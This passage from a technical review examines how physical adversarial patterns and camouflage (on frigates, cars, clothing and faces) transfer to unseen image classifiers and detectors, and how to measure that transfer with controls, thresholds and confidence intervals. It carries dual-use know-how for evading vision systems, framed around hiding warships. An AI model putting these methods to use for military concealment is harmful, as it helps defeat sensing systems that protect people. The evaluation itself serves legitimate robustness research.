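With only two classes, a military confidence below 25% means a civilian confidence above 75%, so a pattern that reached the goal would make all four networks return "civilian". The researchers, however, describe this as making the networks less confident instead of fooling them completely.

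With the multi-source pattern applied, each network classified at least two of the six frigates as civilian and at least one as military, and several of the military classifications were uncertain. This pattern still transferred more broadly than the single-source pattern, which fooled its source ResNet-18 on five photographs but the narrow-data ResNet-34 on only one.

The comparison does not show better transfer, because ResNet-34 was now one of the sources. Løkken and colleagues report results for this pattern only on the four networks used to make it. These results show that one pattern can partly fool four networks at once, but not that it would fool a fifth. A test of transfer needs a held-out model. They could have tested the pattern on the three broad-data classifiers they already had, without further training. They could also have made the pattern on three of the ResNets and tested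 it on the fourth.

### Two multi-model studies from 2026

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, April 2026) left out one detector at a time. Its method adjusts the weights α during optimisation so that no one detector dominates. The main patch used YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN as sources, so SSD was the only unseen detector among the three tested. SSD has a different architecture from both, although an old one.

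The table gives AP in per cent on COCO photographs, averaged over object classes. The white patch is the control pattern that lowered AP the most.

| Source models | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (white patch) | 53.8 | 45.6 | 52.1 |
| YOLOv5 and SSD | 33.1 | 33.9 (unseen) | 21.0 |
| Faster R-CNN and SSD | 28.2 (unseen) | 28.3 | 29.0 |
| YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN | 23.6 | 29.3 | 32.1 (unseen) |
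| all three | 22.9 | 29.4 | 30.7 |

The patches clearly transferred, lowering each unseen detector's AP by 12 to 26 points compared with the white patch. This drop was 72% to 93% as large as the one from the patch made on all three detectors. But that patch was a compromise that worked less well against SSD, whose AP was 21.0 with the patch made on only SSD and YOLOv5 and 30.7 when Faster R-CNN was added.

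YOLOv5's AP was lower when it was unseen (28.2) than when it and SSD were the source models (33.1). The model it is paired with evidently matters, but some of the difference may come from where each optimisation happened to stop, so small gaps between the rows are weak evidence for one combination over another.

SSD also influenced the choice of the main patch. The researchers chose the pair YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN because the patch made on them gave the lowest average AP over all three detectors, including SSD. That average was only 0.2 points lower than the next-best pair's.

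It is less clear how much the second source contributed. AdvPatch, an earlier method with YOLOv5 as its only source, lowered SSD's AP to 37.5 on COCO and 28.8 on the VOC photographs, while the new patch lowered it to 32.1 and 26.3. But the two methods differ in more than the number of sources, and Zhu and colleagues do not report results for a patch made by their own method on a single detector. For printed patches, they show example photographs but give no success rates.

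A month later, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, described the car camouflage that they tried on a 1:18 model. To choose its source models from a pool of detectors, they started with the two whose gradients had the lowest cosine similarity, then repeatedly added the detector least similar to those already chosen. They ended up with YOLOv3, ConvNeXt, Swin-T and ViTDet, a mixture of convolutional networks and transformers.

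The rest of the pool served as unseen targets. Some were very similar to the sources. For example, Swin-S is a larger version of Swin-T, and both used the same detection method, Mask R-CNN. Others, such as the PVT transformers, had less in common with the sources. The main results are averages over convolutional networks and over transformers, so they do not show how much of the success came from targets similar to the sources. An attack counted as successful if the detector's confidence in the car fell below 50%.

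| Test | Source models | Unseen convolutional networks | Unseen transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.0% |
| 1:18 model car | 65.7% | 72.8% | 70.6% |

The unseen detectors were easier to fool than the source models in both tests. This is consistent with the arithmetic for four perpendicular gradients, but the source models may also have been harder to fool in general. The comparisons included a plain car and other optimised camouflages, but no control pattern.

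Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, two closely related detectors, were a much poorer pair of sources than combinations of dissimilar networks. Going from two sources to four improved transfer, but adding a fifth, RTMDet, helped little. The researchers explain that the other four already covered most of its gradient, which agrees with the first-order account. However, they selected the sources using gradients from the whole pool, including the later targets, and a navy could not do this for a classifier it has never had access to.

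Dissimilar source models are also harder to optimise against together. If one network's loss falls when a car door becomes lighter and another's falls when it becomes darker, the two gradients cancel there. One gradient may also be much longer than the other. If two perpendicular gradients have lengths of 10 and 1, the cosine between their sum and the shorter one is only about 0.1, so the optimisation does little to reduce that network's loss.

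Liu, Wang and colleagues therefore divide the texture into small squares. In each square, they make the gradients perpendicular and equally long, then give more weight to the networks that are hardest to fool. Using squares of 16 by 16 pixels instead of treating the whole texture at once raised success on the unseen convolutional networks from 71% to 82%, and on the unseen transformers from 74% to 80%. Removing another part of the method, a term that disturbs the detectors' internal features, lowered success on the unseen convolutional networks to 69%, even with all four sources.

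A camouflage made using only Swin-T and YOLOv3 lowered the AP of Swin-T from 94% to 41%. It also lowered the AP of two detectors that were not used to make it, Cascade R-CNN (from 90% to 22%) and a version of DINO (from 81% to 17%). It transferred less consistently to segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel. The IoU between the predicted and true areas of the car fell from 85% to 55% for MaskFormer, but only from 84% to 80% for SAN.

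These studies chose source models with different architectures, but none deliberately combined sources with different training data. If shared cues explain transfer, varying the training data could matter as much for the frigate as varying the architecture. The Norwegian group could have made one pattern using both the narrow-data and the broad-data ResNet-18. Because the broad data set contains the narrow one, a fair test would need a target trained on ship photographs from elsewhere, such as a navy's own archive.

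## Choosing the number that shows transfer

Suppose a navy tests its finished pattern on a classifier trained on its own archive of ship photographs, and the classifier labels 42% of the painted frigates "civilian". That figure measures transfer only if the classifier would have recognised those frigates without the paint.

### Attack success rate

Say the navy has 1,000 photographs of frigates, each in a plain and a painted version.

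| | Right with the pattern | Wrong with the pattern | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without the pattern | 560 | 240 | 800 |
| Wrong without the pattern | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| All photographs | 580 | 420 | 1,000 |

The attack success rate is the share of photographs in the first row that the pattern turns into errors, or 240 / 800 = 30%. Counting errors across all the photographs gives 420 / 1,000 = 42%, but that figure would be 20% even with an unpainted hull. Using only the first row corrects for this, as does the destruction rate discussed earlier.

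Physical tests rarely provide such pairs, because no two photographs of a real object are identical. The experimenter then has only two error rates, m₀ without the pattern and m₁ with it. These still give a minimum for the attack success rate:

(m₁ − m₀) / (1 − m₀)

In the example, this is (0.42 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 27.5%. The true rate is slightly higher because the classifier got 20 frigates right only when they were painted.

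The correction can be large. Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, trained four transformers to decide whether a picture shows a person, and optimised creased, cloth-like patches to make them miss people. To calculate the success rate, they divide the misses by all pictures of people. The correction is small for three of the networks, which recognised over 99% of people without a patch. The fourth, based on DINOv3, recognised only 68.58%. Its reported success rate is 65.17%, but the formula gives a minimum of 49%.

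Even that minimum is uncertain, because the paper reports two accuracies for this network on clean pictures, 81.00% and 94.20%. The recognition rate of 68.58% corresponds to the 81.00% accuracy. Since half the test pictures show people, an accuracy of 94.20% would imply a recognition rate of at least 88%, and the minimum would then be about 61%.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach*, also count all test images. They rendered a car with and without their camouflage and hid part of it. Even without camouflage, the detector missed the car in 82% to 89% of the images, depending on the distance, when 70% to 90% of the car was hidden. It missed the camouflaged car in every image, which they take as evidence of strong robustness to occlusion.

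At 5 metres, the detector missed the plain car in about 310 of 360 images, so only the other 50 or so could show whether the camouflage had any effect. The camouflage worked in all of them, so the success rate, properly calculated from those images alone, is still 100%, but they make up only about a seventh of the total.

Ordinary misses may also explain why the camouflage's success rate rose slightly beyond 40 metres in their distance test. The rate for the plain car also rose, from 2.92% at 40 metres to 15.14% at 50 metres.

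### Control patterns and the adversarial part

Leaving out the ordinary errors does not separate the effect of the optimisation from that of covering an object with any bold design. Cools and colleagues placed patches that covered 30% to 60% of the picture at random positions, so a plain grey square might have hidden many of the people too. They leave the comparison with noise and other unoptimised patches to future work.

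A control pattern has the same size, place and colours as the adversarial pattern, but nobody has optimised it. The difference between the two is the adversarial part of the effect:

adversarial part = score with the control − score with the optimised pattern

The score can be AP or accuracy. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* uses the difference in score between control and optimised patterns as its main measure. In one of its tests, the researchers pasted the patterns over people in ordinary photographs instead of replacing their clothes. AP was 0.45 with the controls and between 0.39 and 0.42 with the optimised patterns, so optimisation lowered AP by at most 0.06.

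Li and colleagues also tested a car covered in a plain noise texture. Averaged over three detectors, the noise lowered AP by 0.214, 30% of the 0.716 drop caused by their best camouflage. The table shows how this camouflage, made on YOLOv5, performed on several detectors. The last two columns are calculated from their AP values, and the final column is the adversarial part of the drop divided by the AP under noise.

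| Detector | AP, plain | AP, noise | AP, optimised | Total drop | Adversarial part | Share of AP under noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 (source) | 0.979 | 0.781 | 0.088 | 0.891 | 0.693 | 89% |
| YOLOv7 | 0.979 | 0.874 | 0.112 | 0.867 | 0.762 | 87% |
| Mask R-CNN | 0.961 | 0.917 | 0.406 | 0.555 | 0.511 | 56% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 0.988 | 0.968 | 0.506 | 0.482 | 0.462 | 48% |
| DETR | 0.969 | 0.719 | 0.286 | 0.683 | 0.433 | 60% |
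| RT-DETR | 0.798 | 0.426 | 0.053 | 0.745 | 0.373 | 88% |

The total drop was much larger for the transformer RT-DETR than for Cascade R-CNN, but the adversarial part of the drop was larger for Cascade R-CNN. Noise alone caused a drop of 0.372 for RT-DETR and only 0.020 for Cascade R-CNN. An experimenter who had not tested the noise texture would have concluded that the camouflage transferred better to the transformer, when half of its effect there needed no optimisation.

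The adversarial part can also be negative. Two older camouflages in the same comparison, ER and DAS, lowered the mean AP by 0.145 and 0.054, less than the noise did. They may have failed to transfer, but the noise may also be a poor match for them, for example because it has stronger contrast or covers more of the car.

The checkerboard and the pieces of cruise ship in the frigate study cannot be used this way, because they were a pass-or-fail test for the networks and gave no score to subtract.

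A single random pattern can mislead as a control, because random patterns differ widely in strength. *Adversarial Camouflage* tested 100 random patterns on each face network. The FaceNet trained on CASIA-WebFace had an average accuracy of 0.844 under them, but individual results ranged from 0.270 to 0.950. Some patterns optimised on other networks did less damage to this FaceNet than the strongest random pattern. For the IResNet-50 trained on Glint360K, the range was only 0.980 to 1.000, so almost any control would have given the same result.

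With many controls, the experimenter can also report where the optimised pattern ranks among them. If there are 100 controls and the pattern beats them all, the result is unlikely to be luck, since a pattern drawn in the same random way as the controls would do so only about once in 101 tries.

The controls need to be tested on the same photographs as the patterns they are compared with. In the face study, five of the ten networks were slightly more accurate with random paint than without any. That IResNet-50, for example, scored 0.997 with paint and 0.988 without. The paint is unlikely to have helped. The unpainted figures were measured on 5,749 people and the painted ones on 100 of them, who were probably a little easier to recognise.

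### The transfer ratio

To put transfer into one number, an experimenter can divide a pattern's effect on the target by its effect on the source:

transfer ratio = adversarial part on the target / adversarial part on the source

The face study's chevrons with free colours, made on TransFace, lowered TransFace's accuracy from 0.999 under random patterns to 0.466, an effect of 0.533. The same chevrons lowered the accuracy of the IResNet-50 trained on IDiff-Face from 0.896 under random patterns to 0.423, an effect of 0.473. The ratio of the second effect to the first is 0.89, so 89% of the white-box effect appears to have transferred.

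That reading assumes the two networks are equally easy to fool. On the FaceNet trained on CASIA-WebFace, the same chevrons had an effect of 0.821, which gives a ratio of 1.54. A pattern cannot transfer by more than 100% in any ordinary sense. The ratio exceeds 1 because FaceNet is more sensitive to paint than TransFace is.

Comparing two patterns on the same target avoids this problem. The IResNet-50 trained on IDiff-Face scored 0.507 under the chevrons made on that same network, an effect of 0.389. The chevrons made on TransFace had an effect of 0.473 on it, so the ratio of the two effects is 0.473 / 0.389 = 1.22. It exceeds 1 because a pattern from another source can have a larger effect than the white-box one.

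The 1.22 is approximate because the 0.896 comes from a smaller sample of people. The ratio would be 1.24 if the true value were 0.85, and 1.19 if it were 0.95.

Both kinds of ratio become unstable when the denominator is small. With the fixed palette, the chevrons made on TransFace left its accuracy at 0.957, an effect of just 0.042. Their effect on the CASIA-WebFace version of FaceNet was 0.521, so the first kind of ratio is about 12. This ratio is high because the chevrons barely worked on TransFace, not because they transferred extraordinarily well. If TransFace's accuracy under random patterns were 0.01 lower, the ratio would rise to about 16.

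Ratios of uncorrected success rates are even worse. *VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several clothing designs on computer-rendered people, using eight detectors. AdvYOLO, an older design optimised on Faster R-CNN for this comparison, hid people from that detector in 2.70% of cases and from SSD in 36.56%, a ratio of 13.5. The paper's table has no miss rates for plain clothes, but SSD missed at least 24.78% of people under all ten patterns, so it probably misses many people whatever they wear.

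### Low baselines

RT-DETR and Cascade R-CNN swap order again in the last column of the car table. The noise had already reduced RT-DETR's AP to 0.426, so the adversarial part could be at most 0.426. It was 0.373, or 88% of that maximum. On Cascade R-CNN, the camouflage removed more AP in absolute terms but only 48% of what the noise had left.

An absolute drop in AP understates the effect on a detector that starts with a low AP, as the smallest YOLO models do in the Voronoi study. A relative drop can exaggerate the effect, since a fall from 0.04 to 0.02 counts as a 50% drop even though the detector was already useless.

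The absolute drop is closer to what a navy would notice in practice, since it reflects how much detection the pattern prevents. The relative drop is better for judging whether two networks share a weakness, because it accounts for their different starting scores. Readers can calculate both if the experimenter publishes the plain, control and optimised scores.

### When AP and miss rate disagree

A pattern can raise a detector's AP and its miss rate at the same time, or lower both. Suppose a set of photographs shows four ships, and the detector returns one correct box for each ship, plus one false box. The threshold for the miss rate is 0.5.

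| Paint | Confidence of the four correct boxes | Confidence of the false box | AP | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 25% |
| pattern X | 0.85, 0.75, 0.65, 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0% |
| pattern Y | 0.48, 0.45, 0.40, 0.35 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 100% |

Pattern X raises the lowest-scoring ship above the detection threshold of 0.5, so the detector misses no ships. But it also creates a false box that scores higher than any ship, which lowers AP. Pattern Y lowers every ship's score below the threshold but keeps it above the false box's score. AP is then perfect, although a user who applies the threshold would see no ships.

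The wrapped Peugeot produced disagreements in both directions, as described earlier.

The miss rate is the better measure for the navy if it knows the other side's threshold. It usually won't, and AP has the advantage of covering all thresholds. To detect a uniform loss of confidence, which may be the main effect of a worn pattern, an experimenter can also record the average confidence of the correct boxes. In this example, this average falls from 0.71 to 0.42 under pattern Y.

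### Thresholds

The Peugeot test used a threshold of 0.25, while Li and colleagues used 0.5, so a box with a confidence of 0.40 counts as a detection in the Peugeot test but as a miss in theirs. The different thresholds could therefore explain part of the gap between the modest miss rates on the real car and the near-total success in their simulations.

Using the same threshold for every detector can make equal losses of confidence look different. If one detector gives most real ships a confidence of 0.9 and another gives them only 0.6, then at a threshold of 0.5, lowering both scores by 0.2 hides ships from the second detector but not from the first. A fairer test would set each detector's threshold so that all of them return the same number of false boxes on the same unpainted scenes.

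Reporting several thresholds also helps, as Yan and colleagues do for a drone video of a person wearing their printed shirt and trousers. However, their success rate for the video is the share of all frames in which the detector missed the person, whatever the cause.

The success rate also depends on how much the detector's box must overlap the real object. Yan and colleagues varied this IoU criterion and kept the confidence threshold at 0.5. The table gives the success rates on Faster R-CNN, the source model, for their design and two earlier ones.

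| Pattern | IoU 0.01 | IoU 0.1 | IoU 0.3 | IoU 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvTexture | 8.12% | 12.08% | 37.22% | 62.20% |
| UV-Attack | 43.96% | 43.28% | 45.42% | 46.60% |
| VFACamou | 93.10% | 93.02% | 93.34% | 93.18% |

AdvTexture seldom hides the person completely. Faster R-CNN usually still draws a confident box that overlaps the person, but the box fits so badly that it counts as a miss at an IoU threshold of 0.5. AdvTexture succeeds more often than UV-Attack at that threshold, but at 0.1 UV-Attack succeeds more than three times as often as AdvTexture. A navy that wants to hide a frigate should prefer the 0.1 threshold, because a box around half the hull still reveals the ship.

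The success rate should not fall as the IoU threshold rises, because a box that doesn't reach 0.1 doesn't reach 0.3 either. But some published rates do fall, by up to 1.9 percentage points for VFACamou on YOLOv8. The runs probably used different random poses or views, so differences of one or two points between patterns mean little.

Li and colleagues describe a rule with no overlap requirement, under which an image counts as a success only if every box in it has a confidence below 0.5. Taken literally, the rule would count a confident box on a lamp post against the camouflage, even if the detector had missed the car.

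### Degraded images need a degraded baseline

Fog, noise or low contrast over a whole photograph also impairs a detector's performance when nobody has attacked it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the dependability of autonomous surface vehicles through robustness benchmarking*, measured this on three collections of photographs taken at sea and on inland waterways. They applied 25 kinds of synthetic damage at five levels of severity each, and used no adversarial patterns.

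Their basic measure is mAP50, which is AP at an IoU of 0.5 averaged over the classes of object. For each kind of damage c, they calculate the share of it that the detector keeps:

r(c) = (1/5) Σₛ mAP50(c, s) / mAP50(clean)

The sum runs over the five levels of severity s. The next table gives this share for the SeaShips collection.

| Detector | Gaussian noise | Low contrast | Fog | Motion blur |
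|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n (smallest YOLOv8) | 76.1% | 57.0% | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| YOLOv8x (largest YOLOv8) | 83.7% | 69.6% | 98.2% | 99.4% |
| SSD with ResNet-18 | 58.1% | 64.0% | 81.9% | 97.2% |
| RT-DETR with ResNet-50 | 87.1% | 93.8% | 99.4% | 97.5% |

YOLOv8n lost 43.0% of its mAP50 under low contrast, falling from 99.3% on clean images to an average of about 57%. RT-DETR lost only 6.2%.

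Now suppose the navy tests a pattern on YOLOv8n and obtains these AP values (the painted ones are invented):

| Photographs | Plain frigate | Painted frigate | Drop | Drop as a share of the plain AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 39% |
| low contrast | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 30% |

If the experimenter compares the painted frigate with the plain one, both in low contrast, the drop is only 0.17, so low contrast has weakened the pattern by either measure. If the plain frigate is instead taken from clear photographs, the drop is 0.59, and the pattern wrongly seems to have become stronger.

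When only the paint fades, the plain ship stays the same and its baseline does not change. The control pattern still has to fade by the same amount as the adversarial one, since a faded checkerboard also disturbs a classifier less than a fresh one. In general, if D is the degradation and S is the score,

adversarial part after degradation = S(D(control)) − S(D(optimised pattern))

where D is identical in both terms.

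Neglecting this can also create a false effect of depth. Wang and colleagues tested RT-DETR with three ResNets under Gaussian noise. It kept 73.0% of its mAP50 with ResNet-18, 79.8% with ResNet-34 and 87.1% with ResNet-50. In noisy photographs, a deeper detector of this kind would therefore seem to resist a painted pattern better even if the paint had no effect.

Training data has a similar influence. YOLOv8n kept 95.8% under motion blur when trained and tested on the Singapore Maritime Dataset, but only 87.3% on SSAVE, a small collection from Belgian waterways. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the blurred images already in the Singapore dataset. The two datasets also show different objects, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training data, but it does show that each detector needs its own baseline.

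The experimenter also cannot work out the baseline for combined degradations from the baseline for each one. Raindrops on the lens reduced YOLOv8n's mAP50 on SeaShips by 1.7%, and low contrast reduced it by 43.0%. If the two acted independently, the detector would keep 0.983 × 0.570, or 56%, of its mAP50. With both present, it kept 40.5%. A navy that photographs a frigate with a worn pattern through a wet lens in low contrast therefore also needs photographs of one without the pattern under the same conditions.

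## Test images, repeat runs and held-out models

A navy that tests a painted frigate on six photographs wants to know how well the pattern would work on thousands. The result could have been different with another six photographs, another run of the optimisation or another network of the same type.

### What six photographs can establish

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a rule that captures the true success rate in at least 95% of experiments. If a pattern fools the classifier on none of n photographs, the upper end u of the exact interval is the rate at which such a run of failures would have a 2.5% chance:

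(1 − u)ⁿ = 0.025

For n = 6, this gives u = 0.46. The table shows the intervals for three counts that occur in the frigate grid.

| Photographs on which the classifier is fooled | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 6 | 0% | 0% to 46% |
| 1 of 6 | 17% | 0.4% to 64% |
| 5 of 6 | 83% | 36% to 99.6% |

The narrow-data pattern fooled its source model on five photographs, which rules out a true rate below 36%. It fooled the broad-data ResNet-18 on none, but that count alone is compatible with a true rate as high as about 46%. The confidences are more informative than the counts. Løkken and colleagues saw no loss of confidence in the broad-data classifiers, so a rate that high seems unlikely.

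All three broad-data classifiers returned "military" for each of the same six photographs. These results can't be treated as 18 independent tests, because a frigate with an unmistakable outline may be easy for all three networks. A fair upper limit therefore lies between 19%, the limit for 18 independent tests, and 46%.

The source model was fooled on five photographs that did not fool the broad-data ResNet-18, and the reverse never happened. If the two networks were equally easy to fool, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and all five would go the same way with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. This is the largest contrast in the grid, and it just misses the conventional 5% significance level. With six photographs, two networks can reach that level only if they differ on all six, in the same direction each time.

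For larger samples, the margin of error is about 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of photographs. When p is 0.5, a margin of 10 percentage points requires about 96 independent photographs, and a margin of 5 points requires about 384.

### Many photographs of the same ship

Photographs of one ship are not independent. If the pattern fails on a frigate because her radar mast gives her away, it will probably fail in the next photograph of her too. Let ρ be the correlation between the results for two photographs in the same group, which is 0 if one result is no guide to the other and 1 if they always agree. With n photographs in groups of m, the effective number of independent photographs is

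n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For 200 photographs in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, the effective sample size is 200 / 8.2, or about 24. At a rate of one half, the margin of error is about 20 points, compared with 7 points for 200 independent photographs.

Taking more photographs of the same eight ships hardly helps, because the effective number of photographs cannot exceed 8 / 0.3, or about 27. Spreading the 200 photographs over 40 ships, with five of each, raises the effective number to about 91.

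In the trial with painted faces, each pattern appears in 200 photographs without glasses, ten of each person. If results for the same person have a correlation of 0.3, these are equivalent to about 54 independent photographs. *Adversarial Camouflage* also reports that recognition was 1.88 points more accurate when participants wore glasses. The photograph counts imply that only eight people were photographed with glasses, so this difference could easily be due to who those eight were.

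The Peugeot test used only one car. Its 394 photographs can show how well the film worked on that car on those days, but more photographs of the same car would not show how much the result varies between cars.

An experimenter with enough ships can use a cluster bootstrap instead of guessing ρ. The experimenter draws whole ships at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until there are as many as in the original set, then recalculates the success rate from all their photographs. After a few thousand rounds of this, the middle 95% of the success rates gives an interval that allows for the grouping of photographs by ship. With only eight ships, this interval tends to be too narrow.

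### The same scene with and without the pattern

Some photographs are hard to classify whatever the paint, and comparing the same scene with and without the paint removes much of this variation. Suppose a classifier makes 20 errors on 100 photographs of plain frigates and 30 errors on 100 photographs of painted ones. If the two sets show different scenes, the difference of 10 percentage points has a margin of error of about 12 points, so it could be due to chance.

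Now suppose both sets show the same 100 scenes. The classifier misclassifies both versions of 18 scenes, only the painted version of 12, and only the plain version of 2. The difference is still 10 points, but the margin of error falls to about 7 points. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

Matched pairs of images, with and without the pattern, are easy to make in a digital test. They are much harder to get outdoors, and Di and colleagues acknowledge that changes in light and camera position prevented them from getting pairs for the Peugeot. They could have used two identical cars, one wrapped and one plain, and photographed both from the same spots within minutes. They would then have needed to move the film to the other car and repeat the photographs, in case one car was easier to detect.

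### Several patterns and several networks

In most large studies of transfer, the experimenters compute a new, faint perturbation for each photograph. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) compared more than 30 methods on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, so each method's score is an average over 5,000 separate optimisations. A painted pattern comes from a single optimisation, however many photographs the experimenter takes of it. If that run happened to go well or badly, taking more photographs makes the pattern's score more precise but doesn't remove the effect of luck.

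The remedy is to optimise several patterns on each source model, each from a different random starting point, and report the average and spread of their results. The Norwegian group reports one pattern for each source model.

The target models need repeats for the same reason. Suppose depth has no effect, but retraining a network from a different random start typically shifts its success rate by 10 points (one standard deviation). The difference between one ResNet-18 and one ResNet-34 then has a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or about 14 points, and a gap of 20 points or more would appear by chance about one time in six. With five networks of each depth, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to about 6 points, and the chance of such a gap falls to about one in 600.

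The frigate grid, as mentioned earlier, has no such repeats. Retraining should be affordable, since the narrow data set has only 3,600 images.

Li and colleagues' benchmark, TA-Bench, gives some idea of how much training can matter. It includes three transformers, ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B, that share an architecture but were trained differently. When one attack used each of them in turn as its source, the other networks still correctly classified 36% of the altered images for ViT-B, 19% for DeiT-B and 25% for BEiT-B. Retraining with only a new random start would probably produce smaller differences.

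Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) had more repeats at each depth in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*. Their sources included six ResNets at each of three depths (18, 34 and 50 layers), trained with and without aids such as distorted training images. They sent faintly altered photographs to four commercial image recognition services. In object recognition, using the 34-layer or 50-layer sources instead of the 18-layer ones changed the services' error rate by 0.2 percentage points, well within the margin of error. In classifying faces by gender, the 50-layer sources did about 2 points worse.

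These margins are probably somewhat too narrow, because the analysis treats 648 results as independent although they come from only 18 networks. The study also varied the depth of the source, whereas the frigate grid varied the depth of the target.

### Reporting the best of ten

Running an optimisation several times is useful only if the experimenter reports every result. Suppose ten patterns each have a true success rate of 40%, and each is tested on six photographs. Each pattern will fool the classifier on 2.4 photographs on average, but the best of the ten will average 4.2. The chance that at least one pattern succeeds on four or more is 86%, so an experimenter who reports only the best pattern will usually report a success rate of at least 67%.

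More photographs reduce the inflation but don't remove it. With 96 independent photographs for each pattern, the best of ten would still score about 48%. The experimenter can remove the inflation by choosing the pattern on one set of photographs and reporting its score on a second set, where its expected rate is again 40%.

Choosing the best pattern is legitimate, since a navy would paint only one design and some designs are better than others, as the wide differences between the random face patterns showed. But the average score, rather than the best pattern's score, shows what one run of the method is likely to produce.

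The face study reported the best of ten optimisations for each source and used the same 1,680 people for both the optimisation and the first evaluation. With so many people, luck in picking the best run probably added no more than about 2 points. The larger risk is that the patterns suited those particular people. The painted trial was a fairer test in this respect because it used 20 new people.

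Comparisons between methods are also unfair if one method gets more attempts or more computation. *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examined five methods that randomly distort the image during optimisation. Newer methods had averaged the gradient over several distorted copies at each step, while the older ones had used only one. When every method used the same number of copies, the oldest, DI, transferred best.

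The same applies to expectation over transformation. Comparing two camouflages is a fair test of the methods used to make them only if the designers used similar numbers of distortions and optimization steps.

Testing a method on top of a weak attack can also exaggerate the method's benefit. In TA-Bench, adding a method called NAA to a basic attack lowered the attacked networks' average accuracy from 92% to 73%. Li and colleagues then improved the basic attack with several random distortions and a better optimiser. The improved attack alone lowered accuracy to 42.4%, and adding NAA left it at 42.6%, so NAA no longer helped.

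### Held-out images and held-out models

A pattern may work better on the photographs used to design it than on new ones. Løkken and colleagues do not say that they kept their six test photographs out of the generator's training, and they probably did not. The effect may be modest, because the generator trained on 500 images and appears to produce one fixed pattern for all of them. The group could have checked this by marking out the painted area on some of the 100 frigate photographs it had used to test the classifiers.

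It's safer to hold out whole ships than individual photographs. The Norwegian images come from a website for ship enthusiasts, who may photograph one frigate dozens of times, so a random split of the photographs would put the same ship, and perhaps the same harbour, in both the training and test sets. If the navy wants to know how the pattern would work on a new class of ship, it's safer to hold out whole classes.

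Some networks should also be kept out of tuning and used only for testing. Li and colleagues tuned each method's settings on 500 separate photographs and ten networks, then also tested the methods on 15 networks not used for tuning. Most of their conclusions held on the new networks, but a different method ranked first.

A held-out network may still be closely related to the source. The next table shows the accuracy of nine networks under an attack from TA-Bench, first with ResNet-50 as the source and then with the transformer ViT-B.

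| Target | Source: ResNet-50 | Source: ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | – | 30.0% |
| VGG-19 | 2.7% | 28.3% |
| Inception v3 | 7.9% | 36.4% |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 29.4% | 37.2% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.5% | 33.7% |
| ViT-B | 48.3% | – |
| DeiT-B | 47.6% | 28.8% |
| BEiT-B | 36.8% | 15.6% |
| Swin-B | 47.7% | 23.3% |
| Mixer-B | 38.7% | 25.9% |
| average | 32.0% | 28.8% |

The ResNet-50 attack leaves an average accuracy of 5% on VGG-19 and Inception v3, two older convolutional networks, but 45% on the four transformers. ViT-B is a slightly better source than ResNet-50 over all nine targets, but testing on only the two older networks would make ResNet-50 look much better. A test of transfer should therefore hold out at least one whole family of networks, including its larger and smaller versions.

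A target can also influence the result through the number of optimisation steps. Zhao and colleagues found that some attacks transferred best within ten steps, then stopped improving or got worse. A later version of the study, *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), recommends plotting transfer against the number of steps. But if the designer uses that plot to decide when to stop, the pattern depends partly on the networks in the plot, so the final score has to come from other networks.

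### Testing all four combinations

To separate degradation from a change of model, the experimenter has to test a fresh and a worn pattern on both the source and the target. Suppose the first three tests give these attack success rates, and that a control pattern never succeeds:

| | Source model | Target model |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh pattern | 60% | 30% |
| Worn pattern | 40% | ? |

Wear lowers the pattern's success rate on the source model from 60% to 40%. Changing to the target model lowers the rate from 60% to 30%, even with fresh paint. If the two losses add, the worn pattern should succeed on 60 − 20 − 30 = 10% of photographs with the target. If they multiply, it should succeed on 60 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 20%, because wear leaves two thirds of the effect and the change of model leaves half. A result of 30% would mean that wear did no further harm on the target.

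If wear and the change of model each remove 40 of the 60 points, adding the losses would give an impossible rate of −20%. Multiplication is therefore a better first guess when the losses are large, but only the fourth test can confirm it.

Telling 10% from 20% takes many photographs because the errors in all four rates combine. To estimate the departure from simple addition to within 10 points, the experimenter needs about 330 independent photographs for each combination. Using the same scenes in all four combinations would usually reduce this number.

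The Peugeot test cannot fill such a table because it has no results for the source model, YOLOv3. The face study comes closer to filling it, if we treat the change from generated images to painted faces as the degradation. The table shows the adversarial part of the chevrons' effect, with the random pattern as the control. The two predictions are for real faces.

| Network | Generated images | Real faces | Predicted if losses add | Predicted if losses multiply |
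|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFace (source) | 0.46 | 0.06 | – | – |
| IResNet-18 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| IResNet-50, Glint360K | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| FaceNet, VGGFace2 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| average of all nine targets | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

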